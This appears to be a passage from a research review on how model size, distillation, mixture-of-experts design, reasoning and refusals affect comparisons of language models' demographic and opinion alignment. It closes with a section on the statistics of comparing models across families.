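What the student learns depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, a student trained on those probabilities can learn the same split, but one trained only on the teacher's top answer learns to give that answer every time. Training on poll results showed a similar contrast, and a 7B model improved little when trained only on each group's most popular answer.

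Distillation doesn't always pass a teacher model's biases to its student unchanged. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students usually agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged widely on unfamiliar ones. Agreement was higher when the two models were closer in size. Students could amplify any bias that remained in the teacher, and more capable teachers didn't always produce less biased students. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found standard performance scores don't always show such changes.

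*Cyborg Data* (2025), a study of essay marking, replaced some human marks with marks from a teacher model. The more marks it replaced, the lower the average mark became for every demographic group examined. A student model trained on such data could match human marks less closely for all groups without favouring any of them.

None of these studies measured opinions, so the effect on demographic alignment is still conjecture. If a small model reproduces the answers of a larger model in the same family, the two will look alike and a comparison will understate the effect of size. If the copying distorts those answers, the distortion will look like an effect of size.

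### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model needs memory for all its parameters, but the amount of computation depends mostly on the active ones, those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but only about 37 billion active ones. An ordinary, or dense, 8B model uses nearly all its parameters for every token.

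A chart of alignment against size can change a lot depending on whether it uses total parameters or active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. GPT-OSS 120B has more than five times as many total parameters as GPT-OSS 20B, but only about 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion and 3.6 billion). Both have fewer active parameters than Llama 8B. The two GPT-OSS models had almost the same covert bias in the ImplicitBBQ test. That could mean that size makes little difference to covert bias, or that covert bias depends on the number of active parameters, which differs little between the two models.

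The experts in a mixture-of-experts model might specialise in text about particular groups, so the model could represent groups in a way that a dense model can't. In *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) looked for such specialisation in five open models with 7 to 47 billion total parameters. They compared neutral prompts with prompts that named a group, such as "The female doctor said that". All five models routed the two kinds of prompt differently.

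The researchers then turned down the experts that responded most to group names. In OLMoE and one Qwen model, this changed the set of experts for more than 99% of tokens in the adjusted layers. Yet the share of sentence pairs in which a model preferred the more stereotypical sentence changed by at most 1.3 percentage points in any model. In OLMoE, it fell from 68.4% to 67.8%.

The routers thus respond to group names, but Lee and colleagues found no small set of experts that controls stereotypes. They chose the strength of the adjustment using some of the sentences in the final test, which should have made the effect look larger, if anything. They tested models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and measured a preference for stereotypes, not a mismatch with people's opinions, so any effect of the mixture-of-experts design on alignment is unproven.

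### Reasoning before answering

Many frontier models reason before they answer, while most of the small-model studies recorded immediate answers. Developers typically train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), most of the training methods tend to concentrate a model on one solution. This may be unsuitable for questions on which people disagree, even though it works for equations.

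*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The two models at each size were built on the same base. They predicted what percentage of people would label a post hateful or emotional, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. The table shows their average error, in percentage points, on items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. Each size and dataset has equal weight.

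| | No example labels | Five example labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 26 | 24 |
| Chat model, step by step | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning model | 25 | 26 |

Reasoning models won only 18% of the matched comparisons on these items, and Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training harms predictions of disagreement. Part of that contrast comes from step-by-step prompting. Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better on average than chat models that answered immediately. All the averages are poor, since always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 17 points on items this divided.

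The reasoning models below 671 billion parameters are also distilled from the largest one, DeepSeek-R1, which means they learned by imitating its reasoning. Only the largest pair therefore directly tests training that rewards correct answers. The researchers read some of that pair's reasoning and found that DeepSeek-R1 mostly applied the labelling guidelines as if everyone would read them the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds.

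Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to make models' answers less varied. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested three open models on simulating individual survey respondents, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the correlation with people's answers rose by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, and hardly changed for Ministral 3. The variance of Gemma 4's answers rose from 83% to 93% of the variance of people's answers. The level of reasoning effort may matter little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew study in which simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high effort.

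Reasoning could raise or lower a frontier model's demographic alignment. Training that rewards single correct answers may make the model worse at predicting the views of groups whose members disagree, but the extra thinking may help it use a persona.

### Refusals and hidden instructions

Excluding missing answers can raise a model's score. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on 50 easy questions and 0.6 on 50 divisive ones, for an average of 0.75. If it refuses 40 of the divisive questions and the researcher drops them, the average rises to 0.85, even though none of its answers has improved. This could benefit both a safety-trained model that avoids sensitive questions and a small model that often breaks the required format.

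When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 8B for percentages on the World Values Survey, 85% of its outputs were refusals or unreadable. The model could answer the same questions with a single number, so it probably had more trouble with the format than with the subject. Only one combination of question and group had enough answers left to calculate the stereotyping index. The result was 0.376, more than ten times the model's median of 0.030 with single answers. Taken at face value, it would make Llama 8B by far the worst of the four models.

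Some frontier models come with instructions that a researcher can't see. Developers of chatbot apps usually put a system prompt, text with rules for the model, before the user's first message. An instruction to stay balanced on political questions could move a model's default answers towards the middle or weaken a partisan persona. Researchers usually test closed models through a programming interface that leaves out the app's prompt, so their results may not describe what app users get. Open models can have a similar problem, because the software that formats a chat sometimes inserts a short default prompt. No study here has measured how these instructions affect demographic alignment, so any effect is conjecture.

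### The statistics of comparing sizes

Even without these differences, the number of separate model families would limit what a comparison can prove about size. Models from one family share training text and tuning methods, and are sometimes trained on each other's outputs, so they aren't independent evidence.

The correlation of 0.85 that Occhipinti and colleagues found between size and overall match had a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.96. That interval treats their 12 models as independent, but the models come from five families. If models in a family were so alike that each family counted as one data point, the interval would be about −0.13 to 0.99, which includes zero. The right interval is somewhere between these two, because models in a family do differ in size.

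A sign test avoids the problem by counting each family once and asking only whether its larger models did better or worse. If size had no effect, each family would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all five would go the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The factor of 2 is there because the families could all improve or all get worse. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so even a unanimous result from five families is not enough. Six unanimous families would give 0.031. Many of the comparisons within families cover only two to four families, and with two the lowest possible p-value is 0.5.

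Adding more questions gives a more precise estimate of how those models behave, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about another developer's models.

A correlation across model families can also reflect differences between developers rather than an effect of size. For example, the larger model could do worse in each of two families, even though size and performance are positively correlated when the families are combined.

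| | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, smaller model | 4B | .80 |
| Developer A, larger model | 8B | .78 |
| Developer B, smaller model | 30B | .88 |
| Developer B, larger model | 70B | .86 |

Across all four models, the score correlates at 0.83 with the logarithm of size, because the developer with the better training also makes the larger models. Conversely, a correlation near zero, like the one Occhipinti and colleagues report between size and the steering effect, could hide a consistent trend within model families.

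A regression that gives each family its own starting level separates the two:

score = level of the family + b × log(parameters)

Here b depends only on comparisons between models in the same family, and it is negative in the example. It still doesn't account for other differences within a family, such as the 70B model coming from a later release than the 8B one.

Ni and colleagues' analysis of size compares only five models: two Llamas, two Qwens and one from DeepSeek. Size and developer therefore change together, and with five points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. For the reasoning models without examples, performance on divided items improved with size on four of the five datasets (correlations of 0.67 to 0.87) and worsened on the fifth (−0.67). None of these correlations is significant.

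Closed models can't be included in these calculations because their developers publish no parameter counts. A researcher can rank them by price, release date or benchmark score, but all three also reflect training, hardware and business decisions. Claude Sonnet costs more than Claude Haiku and is more capable, so it is probably larger, but how much larger is unknown. Without the size ratio, nobody can calculate how fast alignment changes with size between the two, or place either one on a trend line that starts at 8 billion parameters.
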